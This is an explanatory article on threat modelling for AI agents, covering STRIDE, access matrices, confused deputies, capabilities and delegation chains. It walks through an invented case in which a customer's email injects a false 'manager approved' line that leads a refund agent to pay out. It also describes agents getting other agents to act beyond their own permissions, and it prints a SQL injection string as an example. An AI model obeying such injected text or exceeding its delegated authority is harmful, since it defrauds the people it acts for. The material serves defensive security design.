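# Subject-object threat modelling for AI systems: how it differs from threat modelling of ordinary software

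## Background: threat models, subjects and objects, and AI agents

Threat modelling is the part of security engineering that involves studying a system's design, working out what could go wrong and deciding what to do about it. The resulting threat model lists who or what might cause harm, what they could reach and how. Engineers prefer to do this early, since a sketch is easier to change than finished software.

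Common threat modelling methods were developed for ordinary programs, and they rest on an assumption already present in the operating systems of about 1970, that some things in a computer act and others are only acted on. In security theory, users and the programs that run for them are called subjects, while things like files, databases and devices are called objects. An AI agent, meaning a language model that software allows to choose actions and see their results, fits this division less well. An email is ordinarily an object, yet a sentence in it can change what the agent reading it does next, and the agent acts with its user's authority. This raises the question of how much of the conventional method still works for agents, and what it lacks.

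"Subject-object threat modelling" describes a way to analyse a system by listing what acts (the subjects) and what they can act on (the objects), then looking for improper routes from subjects to objects. It is not the name of a standard method. Named methods, chiefly STRIDE and attack trees, came from engineering practice, while the terms "subject" and "object" come from access control theory.

### The four questions

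The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". It organises the work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, traces the wording of the four questions to a slow process of revision between 2006 and 2014 and defends it nearly word by word. People often change the opening question to "What are we building?", but Shostack objects that this brings in the whole system, including parts the team finished long ago and can no longer easily change. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that nobody spends the meeting arguing over what counts as a threat.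 In answer to the third question, a team can reduce a risk, remove it (by dropping a feature, say), accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack's own version of the last question leaves out "enough", because it is hard to say what good enough would be over the long term.

Some people use the word "threat" for the attacker and others for the bad event, as Shostack (2008) observed in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. An older Microsoft memo, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), defines a threat more strictly as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is the unfortunate characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. The words "or otherwise" matter for AI agents because an agent can delete the wrong file without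 an attacker being involved. A threat source can therefore be a person with bad intentions or an accident such as a model's error.

### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

To answer "What are we working on?", most teams draw a data flow diagram. It has four kinds of element:

- An external entity is anything outside the designers' control, such as a person, a website or someone else's system.
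- A process is running code.
- A data store is data at rest, in a file or a database.
- A data flow is information on its way between the other elements, through a function call or over a network.

Shostack reports that Microsoft's diagrams typically had between 10 and 150 elements. Security engineers add a fifth symbol, a dotted line for a trust boundary. Shostack draws it where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, describe it as the border between trusted and untrusted elements and admit that it is perhaps the most subjective of the symbols.

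Their worked example illustrates how the drawing helps. An imaginary company collects accounting files from its salespeople's laptops and analyses them on a server. In the initial diagram, results flow into an analysis database, but nobody reads them. The customer had not mentioned a reader, but somebody must read the data, and the security analysis should include that reader. The second diagram also omits the software on the laptops and shows the whole client side as external entities, because an attacker who controls a laptop can send the server anything.

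One of the drawing rules in the same article is that data never gets from a person's head to a disk by itself; a process must always read or write it. A data store in these diagrams is therefore always passive.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist for answering the question "What can go wrong?" Kohnfelder and Garg introduced its six categories, each of which is the failure of a property that a secure system should have. The definitions and examples below follow *STRIDE chart*, which Shostack (2007) published for Microsoft's developers.

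| Threat | Property that fails | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating something or someone else | Posing as microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Altering a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | "I didn't send that email" |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone without authorisation to see it | Publishing a customer list on a website |
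| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | Crashing a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without proper authorisation | A remote internet user running commands |

Microsoft at first had its developers brainstorm threats from a diagram, and found that the exercise went much better with a second table that pairs each kind of diagram element with the threats that tend to affect it. Practitioners call this technique STRIDE per element.

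| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | yes | | yes | | | |
| Process | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Data flow | | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Data store | | yes | only for logs | yes | yes | |

Only processes receive all six threats. Stores and flows receive the three that can affect something inert: someone can alter the data, read it or make it unavailable. Logs are a special case, because an attacker who deletes the log can then deny what they did. External entities receive the two threats that concern identity and responsibility. Elevation of privilege applies only to processes, which makes sense if only running code can hold and misuse privileges. The table is, in effect, a subject-object analysis that doesn't use those terms.

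The pairing came from two Microsoft engineers' unpublished analysis of vulnerabilities already recorded in the public CVE catalogue and the files of Microsoft's own response centre. Shostack does not claim that it applies universally, and suggests that organisations with other kinds of software might extend or replace it. An empty cell therefore means that Microsoft had seldom needed to issue an update for that combination, at a time when none of its products contained a language model. Hernan and colleagues caution that even if every component resists spoofing by itself, nobody can show that the assembled system does. In their experience, threats often appear only when systems are joined.

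The 1999 memo describes elevation of privilege more broadly than the one-line definition does, and two of its cases still seem relevant. In one, a trusted process runs untrusted data as code. This can happen, for example, after a buffer overrun, where input too long for its allotted memory spills into places that the processor treats as instructions. In the other, a server fails to take on the identity of its client and so performs privileged operations that the client has no right to. This is a form of what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act for them.

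### Attack trees

STRIDE goes through a system part by part, whereas an attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. In the example in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), the goal at the root is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it improperly so that it opens easily later. These four alternatives sit under an OR node, which means any one of them is enough. Further down is an AND node, which means all of its children are required. To get the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

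The notation earns its keep because values pass up the tree by simple rules. Suppose each leaf carries the label possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if at least one child is, and an AND node only if all of them are. Costs work in a similar way:

- cost of an OR node = the lowest cost among its children
- cost of an AND node = the sum of its children's costs

The number at the root is the cost of the cheapest attack, so defending one branch can raise it only as far as the cost of the next-cheapest branch. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If paying that person better raises the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because another branch is now the cheapest (hired thugs, Schneier presumes).

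The method has two weaknesses. The tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of, so Schneier recommends having other people extend it in turn, possibly over months. It also needs a goal at the root, which suits attacks but makes accidents hard to represent. To include a model's own mistakes, an analyst has to put the harm at the root ("the company refunds the wrong person") instead of someone's intention.

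### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

Neither STRIDE nor an attack tree records who is supposed to be able to do what. Access-control theory has a way to record this, which Lampson (1971) described in *Protection* while looking for what the many protection mechanisms of the time had in common. According to Lampson, those mechanisms were originally meant to stop one user's malice or error from harming other users, and people then noticed that the same reasoning applied equally to programs.

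Lampson's model has a set of objects, the things that need protection, and a set of domains, the entities that have access to them. Later writers call Lampson's domains "subjects" and his access attributes "rights". The access matrix *A* has a row for each subject and a column for each object. The cell *A*[*s*, *o*] holds a set of rights, such as read and write, and subject *s* may perform operation *r* on object *o* only if *r* is in *A*[*s*, *o*]. In Lampson's example, domain 1 owns a file, can read and write it, and has given domains 2 and 3 the right to read it.

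The contents of the cells can change. An object's owner can add rights to any cell in that object's column. A subject that holds a right without owning the object can also pass it on, but only if the right carries a mark that Lampson calls the copy flag. This restriction keeps a half-debugged program from giving away access it received from someone else. Lampson noticed that these rules do not let a domain prevent a subordinate domain from cooperating with an outsider, as when a student's program cheats on a test. Preventing that requires an extra right.

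Real systems rarely store the whole matrix, since most of its cells are empty. *Access Control*, a 1994 overview by Sandhu and Samarati, describes the two usual alternatives. An access control list stores each column with its object, and a capability list stores each row with its subject. The paper also uses a bank account, with the rights inquiry, credit and debit, to show that rights can be more specific than read and write. A clerk with the debit right cannot write a new balance into the record, because only the program that carries out debits can do that.

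Sandhu and Samarati call the distinction between subject and object basic to access control. The terms describe roles in an operation, so the same program can be a subject in one operation and an object in another. For example, a program is a subject when it reads a file and an object when the program that started it suspends or stops it. Lampson's matrix likewise lists the domains among the columns, as objects. Conventional analysis assumes that the roles stay fixed during an operation. When a program reads a file, the file's contents may affect which branch the program takes, but only among branches that a programmer wrote.

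Even ordinary software has exceptions, in which data acts. One is the buffer overrun. Kohnfelder and Garg mention another, the Office macro, a small program that travels inside a document. Engineers can treat both as special cases, though, by repairing the overrun or switching macros off, which makes the data passive again.

The glossary of the classic paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. Principals and subjects often do not correspond one to one. For example, an employee who signs on twice, for two projects, is one principal with two active subjects. A subject's authority is the set of operations it can bring about on objects under the system's rules.

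### The reference monitor

An access matrix protects nothing unless the system enforces it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, is the classic statement of what enforcement requires. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about malicious users who had legitimate accounts and could write programs, a less familiar problem than keeping outsiders away. The panel concluded that the system must let each program reference only what "the user on whose behalf the program is executed" has permission to reference.

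Anderson calls the mechanism a reference monitor. It sits between subjects and objects and checks every reference against the list of authorised ones. It has to meet three criteria:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it, with no way round.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson considers the last of these as important as the others, because without it nobody can know whether the first two hold. The report applies the criteria to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system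 itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too long to analyse completely, and a number of test intrusions had already shown that it could not protect itself.

According to the report, the concept works only if the system has correctly identified every user and the hardware and communication lines are secure. It also does not protect against a subject that misuses its rights. To deal with such misuse, Sandhu and Samarati rely on auditing, which means recording what subjects did so that someone can hold the responsible users to account.

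### The parts of an AI agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make an agent out of one, developers put it in a loop with other software. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the engineers' word "harness" for this surrounding layer, through which the model receives its input, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps state and has effects outside itself. Five parts matter for a threat model:

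- The model chooses the next step.
- The context is everything the model receives when it makes that choice: standing instructions, the user's request, documents, the results of earlier steps.
- The harness is the ordinary program that assembles the context and carries out what the model asks for.
- The tools are the operations on offer, such as searching a database or sending a message.
- The memory is whatever the harness stores in one session and puts back into the context in a later one.

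The loop starts when the harness assembles the context and passes it to the model. The model may respond with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides an agent slightly differently, into model, harness, tools and environment, and warns that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. This division suggests where a reference monitor could go. Anderson's third criterion requires the monitor to be small enough to analyse and test, and a model with billions of weights falls even further short of that than GCOS did. The harness, or the service behind a tool,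 is conventional code that every tool call has to pass through, and a check there can at least be small.

### An example: the refund assistant

Take a small online shop that uses an agent to handle complaints. The refund assistant reads customers' email, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An employee sets it to work and is responsible for it. The shop's policy is to refund a customer who returned the goods or never received them, and never to pay back more than the customer paid. The shop is invented, and its access matrix is about as simple as one can be:

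| | Mailbox | Order records | Refund service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | add a message | none | none |
| Employee | read, reply, delete | read, change | issue a refund |
| Assistant | read, reply | read | issue a refund |

The shop has been reasonably careful. The assistant cannot delete mail or alter orders, and a customer can only put text into the mailbox.

The table omits two things, and both omissions cause problems. The right to issue a refund names an operation, like the debit right on Sandhu and Samarati's bank account, but does not specify which order, how much money or for whose benefit. To control those details, a system needs per-call authorisation, which checks whether a particular tool call, with its argument values, is allowed for a given principal.

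The matrix also lacks a column for the assistant. Lampson listed the domains among the objects, so by that convention the assistant should have a column as well as a row. The column could contain a right called "instruct", which the employee would have and the customer would not. These entries are easy to write down but harder to enforce, because the employee's instructions and the customer's message both reach the model as text in its context.

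### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that its legitimate users did not authorise. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text through the channel where the agent takes its instructions. At the shop, an attacker might get access to the employee's chat window and type that the refund policy no longer applies. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives inside content that the model reads while doing its job, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. NIST, the US standards institute, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when an attacker plants the instructions in data that an agent may take in and the agent then carries out unintended, harmful actions.

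Suppose a customer whose parcel arrived safely writes to ask about delivery times, and adds a line saying that the manager has approved a full refund and that the assistant should issue it at once. The matrix permits the customer to add a message to the mailbox and the assistant to read it. The harness places the text in the context. If the model treats the line as a genuine instruction, it produces a refund call, and the refund service pays because the assistant's row includes "issue a refund". The customer gets the money despite having "none" under the refund service in their own row. A reference monitor that met all of Anderson's criteria while enforcing this matrix would have allowed every access, because each one was authorised.

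Telling the assistant to ignore all requests in email would not help much, because its job is to act on emailed requests such as "Please refund my order, it never came." An honest request and an injected one can have the same grammatical form. They differ in whether the facts and the shop's policy support them, and in whether the writer falsely claims someone else's authority.

Lampson's *Protection* describes an idealised system that guards against this kind of pretence. Processes share nothing and communicate only by messages, and the system puts the sender's number at the front of each message. If process 6389 sends 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot affect the first number. A harness can label text by its source in much the same way. But Lampson's receiver was a program that compared the number with the one it expected, and a programmer could make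 it do so every time. A model, however, has only learned, more or less reliably, to give weight to the labels.

Recent writing on agent security redraws the trust boundaries accordingly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, places boundaries where outside content enters the context, where stored memory enters a new session, where an agent calls a tool, and between agents. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI systems treats prompt assembly as a security boundary, whereas a conventional diagram might well draw that step inside a single process with no boundary marked. The guidance also reports that many teams see failures more often in the gaps between components than at the obvious borders.

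Perplexity (2026), whose agents have millions of users, told NIST that agent architectures change core assumptions about the separation of code and data, the boundaries of authority and the predictability of execution. Threat models for ordinary software have historically separated data flow (the movement of information) from control flow (the instructions a program executes). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 systems for managing what users let their agents do, could not separate the two for agents and merged them into one category, "task flow". Six of the 21 systems came with no threat model.

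## Whose authority an agent uses: the confused deputy problem and delegation

The refund assistant paid a customer who had no right to a refund, although the access matrix permitted every step. This is a confused deputy problem. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

### Hardy's compiler

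Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also wanted statistics on which features of the language people used, so they changed the compiler to write these to a file called STAT in the same directory. To make that possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write any file in SYSX. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. The accident then took four steps:

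1. A user learned the name BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy looks for the faulty line of code and can't find one. The code that writes debugging output is supposed to write to whatever file the user names. The compiler could refuse all names in SYSX, but a user with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until someone other than its programmers added the licence.

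Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It has some authority from its user and some from the licence, but no way to tell the operating system which to apply. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which authority to use. The compiler could then ask to open BILL on its user's authority, and the request would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed authority over things other than files.

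### The formal condition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into a definition. Write a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), meaning operation *o* on resource *r*, and let Priv(*X*) be the set of privileges that *X* holds. There is a confused deputy when, for some user *U*, deputy *D* and privilege (*o*, *r*):

1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*);
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*);
3. *U* sends a request to *D*;
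4. as a consequence of the request, *D* executes (*o*, *r*).

The shop case meets all four conditions. The privilege is issuing a refund, whereas at Tymshare it was writing to BILL. The customer has "none" under the refund service and the assistant has "issue a refund", but the customer sends an email and the assistant pays.

But they also hold for an honest customer whose parcel never came. That customer has "none" in the same cell, and their email also causes the assistant to pay, which is what the shop wants. Gallo deals with this by asking what the requester is entitled to *cause* rather than what they can do directly. When the compiler writes its own statistics, it acts on its own behalf, so the user's rights don't matter. A shopper using a payment gateway can't operate the bank's systems but is entitled to cause the payment. In the forbidden case, the deputy applies its authority to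 a target the request designated, for an action the requester was not entitled to cause.

This separates the two customers correctly, but the shop's access matrix cannot represent the difference, because entitlement depends on whether the parcel arrived. A check would have to look that up in the order records.

Writers on agents also disagree about who *U* is. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), *U* is the authenticated user who started the task. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries and gets them, because the agent has access to the personnel database even though the employee does not. By this definition, the fraudulent refund is not a confused deputy problem, because the employee who set the assistant to work is allowed to issue refunds. The framework would have to cover the refund under another of its four security properties. *Delegation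 Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy as an agent manipulated by injected content into using its legitimate authority for the attacker, which covers the refund but not the salary request.

A threat model needs to cover both cases because they have different remedies. The salary leak disappears if the agent queries the database with the employee's permissions instead of its own. The same change doesn't help at the shop, because the employee's permissions include refunds.

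### Ambient authority and capabilities

The licence was dangerous because the compiler used it without choosing to. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority, which a subject exercises but does not select. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the right person walks up. On Unix, for example, a program asks for a file by name without presenting credentials, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

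Hardy's proposed remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. In the redesigned system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user passes in a capability for the file that should receive debugging output. A user who may not write to BILL has no capability for it, and so cannot direct the compiler's output there. No one has to check file names, and the compiler can work without them.

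Miller and colleagues reject the common view that access control lists and capabilities are two ways to store the same access matrix. With access control lists, a program refers to a file by a name from a shared set, while the right to use the file is stored in a separate list. One party can therefore supply the name and another the right, which is what caused the compiler's error. A capability combines the name and the right, a property Miller and colleagues call "no designation without authority".

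The assistant's right to issue refunds is ambient in this sense. Its tool call gives an order number and an amount, and the refund service checks only the caller's identity. The shop could switch to capabilities. When the warehouse scans a returned parcel, or the carrier reports one lost, ordinary code would create a single-use token for a refund on that order, up to the price paid. The refund tool would accept nothing else. The assistant would then have no token for the customer whose parcel arrived safely, whatever that customer wrote.

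This would stop the fraud, mainly through the code that creates the tokens. The shop has moved the most important part of its refund policy from the model into a program. That is harder to do for a task such as "deal with my inbox" than for refunds.

### When a model does the choosing

An agent usually holds several capabilities at once and has to choose which to use. Miller and colleagues argued in 2003 that removing ambient authority makes it possible for a deputy to avoid confusion, but that the deputy must also keep track of what each capability is for. If it tries every capability until one works, it can be confused just as before. Hardy's compiler could keep track because a programmer decided once which output goes to which reference.

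Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. They defined a small programming language and gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the adversary explicitly designates the target, as with BILL, but not those in which the adversary designates it implicitly. For example, a program might hold references to two files and write to one or the other depending on a number the adversary supplies, which lets the adversary choose the target without naming it. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities are enough, but these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

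A model that reads an email and then picks a tool call does something close to this all the time. If the model has valid refund tokens for orders 17 and 18, a line injected into the email can't create a token for order 19. But it may cause the model not to use the token for order 18, or to tell one customer about another's order in a reply.

Rajani and colleagues studied an alternative, provenance tracking, which follows whose input influenced each value. It prevents the attacks in their language, but it is awkward with a language model because anything in the context may have influenced the output. A cautious tracker would have to mark nearly every tool call as influenced by the customer. Tymshare's hats would not help either. The harness could require each tool call to name the person it is for, but the model would choose the name after reading the same email.

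Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found no framework that enforces the capability discipline all the way from the user to the tool. Some designs pass narrowed references to sub-agents, while others share credentials. They write that combining the discipline with tasks stated in ordinary language is unexplored, and warn that a capability for something as broad as "the email API" still grants too much. Capabilities are therefore a partial remedy for AI agents. They limit what an agent can do, and narrower ones are better, but anyone who can get text in front of the model can still influence which ones it uses.

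### Delegation and the intersection rule

The authority an agent uses has often been delegated several times. A user gives a task to an agent, which may divide it among sub-agents, each with its own context and perhaps its own credentials. Surapani and colleagues point out that even the first delegation, from user to agent, is vague. "Triage these tickets" states a goal but leaves the model to work out the operations. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application act for a user in another, expresses permission in scopes such as "files.read", which don't specify the task or when it ends.

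Delegation can let an email trigger a payment that the user never authorised. Suppose a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service makes the payment. The service can identify the caller but cannot detect that an email prompted the request.

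Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, blames the habit of checking only one principal, typically the most recent caller. Tallam's alternative is a composite principal, which is the whole chain of delegation in order. Each link records an identity, the set of capabilities *K* it held when it delegated, the time, and how long the delegation lasts. The delegating party signs each step, so that nobody can quietly alter the chain. The effective authority of the last agent is what every link has in common:

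*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

Before computing this, the system removes any capability that has expired.

Suppose the shop adds a payments agent, which its finance department also uses to pay suppliers. An employee delegates to the refund assistant, which delegates to the payments agent.

| Right | Employee | Refund assistant | Payments agent | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | yes | yes | | |
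| Change order records | yes | | | |
| Read order records | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Issue a refund | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay a supplier | | | yes | |

When the payments agent acts for this chain, it can only read order records and issue refunds. If an email leads the assistant to request a payment to a fake supplier, the request fails, even though the same agent could make that payment for the finance department.

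Tallam also requires attenuation: each link may receive only a subset of what the previous link held. If every link meets this requirement, the sets are nested and the intersection is just the last set. Taking the whole intersection matters when an agent has rights of its own, as the payments agent does, and it can matter for expiry. Suppose the assistant receives the refund right at noon for ten minutes and passes it on at 12:09 for another ten. The second delegation is allowed because it is no longer than the first, but the chain still loses the right at 12:10, when the assistant's own copy expires.

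The rule doesn't stop the fraudulent refund, because the employee and the assistant both have the right to issue refunds, so that right is also in the intersection. The shop could add the customer to the front of the chain, but the customer's only right is to add a message to the mailbox, so the intersection would be empty and honest customers wouldn't get refunds either. Tallam writes that attenuation rules out the classical confused deputy because the caller's authority limits the deputy's. That is right for Hardy's compiler, where the user was the caller, but the attacker at the shop only wrote something that the agent read, and is not in the chain. The rule does limit the damage to what the employee and the assistant are both allowed to do.

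*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a ceiling on an agent's authority can help a lot. The system gives each agent a grant that fixes the purpose of the work, the kinds of data it may carry, the operations, the permitted destinations and how many further times it may delegate. A monitor outside the model checks every action against the grant. The experiment's 45 attacks combined five office workflows, three places to hide an instruction and three kinds of violation. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the monitor blocked all of these actions. In a separate study of 90 longer, multi-turn runs, the system cut the leakage rate from 0.844 to 0.20, with every task still completed.

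Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a monitor inspecting neither the content nor the quantity of data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. The refund assistant has such a destination, since its job includes replying to customers. Somebody also has to write the first grant, and if it is too broad, the limits the monitor enforces will be too broad as well.

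### Authority that continues from the request

The intersection rule compares sets of rights. It does not account for the reason for an action, which is what distinguishes the two refunds at the shop. Gallo's proof-of-continuity is meant to include that reason in the check.

A request starts a lineage, with a set of privileges *C*₀ that the requester selects from their own. Each later step must prove that it continues the step before it, and its privileges may not grow, so *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ. If a user asks an agent only to summarise a document, *C*₀ contains only the right to do that. If an instruction hidden in the document leads the agent to try to delete files, the deletion is invalid, whatever other credentials the agent holds. The agent keeps those credentials for requests that carry the right to delete, and for its own housekeeping.

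Gallo argues that some such addition is unavoidable. Take two refund calls from the same assistant, for the same order and amount. One happens because the returns desk confirmed the parcel, the other because an email lied about it. A rule that considers only which privileges the assistant holds must treat them alike. From this Gallo derives a theorem that no system can have all three of these properties:

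- Authorisation ignores what caused an action.
- An agent can hold rights of its own alongside those that come with a request.
- Confused deputies cannot occur.

Dropping the second is impractical because services need their own rights to function, and dropping the third gives up safety, so the remaining option is to drop the first. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result helps explain existing fixes. One-time numbers and tokens tied to a particular context work, to the extent they do, because they let the check take some account of where a request came from.

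The hard part is proving that one step continues another. Gallo assumes that unforgeable evidence of this exists and leaves its construction to others. A harness can easily record that a tool call occurred in a session the employee started. It is much harder to record that the employee's instruction caused the call, rather than a sentence in the third email, when both went through the same model. Gallo also acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence might present an action as its own initiative and so start a new lineage with the agent's full rights. The theory so far covers only a single line of steps, but agents often run several sub-agents in parallel and merge the results.

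*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), a follow-up, adds a second limit. A later step must not gain privileges, and it also must not widen the class of executions through which the original authority may continue.

### Failures between agents

When agents work together, one agent can make a confused deputy of another without any outsider being involved. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks a second agent, which has permission, to do it. The second agent mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction. People and ordinary programs can make the same mistake, but Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. The first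 agent can also configure and launch a new agent that has the permission it lacks.

This is Hardy's situation again, with the first agent as the user. The intersection rule works here because the agent without permission is part of the delegation chain. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each delegation and checking it again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. Output from another agent should never count as proof of authorisation. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks for confused-deputy failures. People can also measure how much authority sub-agents inherit in deployed products.

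If someone terminates a supervisor agent, the sub-agents it started can keep running with nobody in charge of them. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down a supervisor should shut down everything below it, and that sub-agents should have a fixed lifespan in case the shutdown signal fails to arrive. They also suggest capping how many sub-agents can run at once and how fast they can call other services. A threat model for ordinary software would list these processes as subjects, but it might not record whether anyone is still responsible for them.

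Stopping an agent and removing its authority are separate controls. In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. A worker that was queued when the user cancelled the task may still run, but the monitor blocks every action it attempts.

A threat model should also record what happens when permissions change halfway through a task, because designs handle this differently. Suppose the assistant delegates a batch of refunds to the payments agent at 14:00, for thirty minutes, and at 14:05 the shop revokes the employee's right to issue refunds. In Tallam's scheme, each link records what the delegator held at the time of delegation, so the payments agent can continue until 14:30 unless the policy engine narrows the chain. Tallam relies on short lifetimes with regular renewal. In DelegateGuard, revoking the employee's grant would block the next refund. Miller and colleagues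 describe a method from 1974 in which the delegator hands out a reference to a forwarder that passes messages on to the real object. Disconnecting the forwarder cuts off everyone who received the reference, however many times it was passed along. Gallo leaves open whether revocation should block only new steps or cancel the whole lineage, but notes that a practical system must decide.

The opposite problem, which Surapani and colleagues call authorisation decay, is permission that nobody takes away. A token may still be valid after the task is finished, and a call that was fine as the first step may be wrong as the fiftieth. More frequent checks help, but if the checks are requests for human approval, people tire of them and start granting broad permissions in advance.

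### Whether the problem is new

Surapani and colleagues write that none of the underlying principles is new, and Tallam presents the composite principal as applying unchanged principles to a changed setting. The best argument for this view is that a confused model does no damage until something executes its tool call, and a monitor can check that call without knowing how the model came to make it. The DelegateGuard test supports this argument well, since the monitor remained effective even though the attack nearly always fooled the models. On this view, the main change is scale, since every agent that acts for someone is a potential deputy.

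The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has instead emphasised the difference. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, has a reliable fix because programmers can send the command and the data separately. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. The Record, reporting on the NCSC's position, adds that traditional fixes for a confused deputy don't apply to language models.

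The strongest version of this argument starts from Hardy's own remedy, capabilities. They helped the compiler because it would reliably use each one for its proper purpose, which a model may not do. Surapani and colleagues insist on old principles, but they also list differences that support this argument: the deputy's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, several people and services share the chain of authority, and the malicious request arrives inside content. The intersection rule could not stop the refund because of this last difference.

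The Record's summary seems too strong. Capabilities and attenuation do apply to agents, provided that ordinary code outside the model enforces them, and they block actions for which the chain has no authority. They do much less to stop an agent from misusing authority it is supposed to have. How much of the risk comes from each problem depends on how finely the designers can divide the authority. With a separate token for each refund, the shop mostly faces the first problem, while a personal assistant that has to read all its owner's mail and write to anyone mostly faces the second. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

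A conventional threat model lists who holds each right. For an agent, it should also list everyone whose text can be in the model's context when it makes each tool call. In the shop example, that means anyone who has the shop's email address.

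## Instructions and data in one input: formal models of agent security

The refund assistant's model receives customers' text in the same form as its instructions. Ordinary software has often had a similar weakness, with database queries as the usual example, and engineers have mostly learned to remove it.

### Data flow and control flow in a database query

Suppose the shop's website lets customers look up an order by surname. A careless programmer builds the database command by pasting the surname into a line of SQL, the usual language for such commands:

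`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Okafor'`

Someone who types `x' OR '1'='1` into the surname box closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true. The database then returns everybody's orders. A parameterised query prevents this by changing the order of events:

1. The program sends the command with a gap in it: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`
2. The database parses the command and settles which operations it will perform.
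3. The program sends the surname separately, and the database compares it with the surnames on file.

By the third step the database no longer parses its input for instructions, so it searches for a customer called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. A conventional threat model can therefore treat data flow and control flow separately. The surname affects which rows the database returns, but an analyst can learn what the program can do by reading its code, without guessing what people might type.

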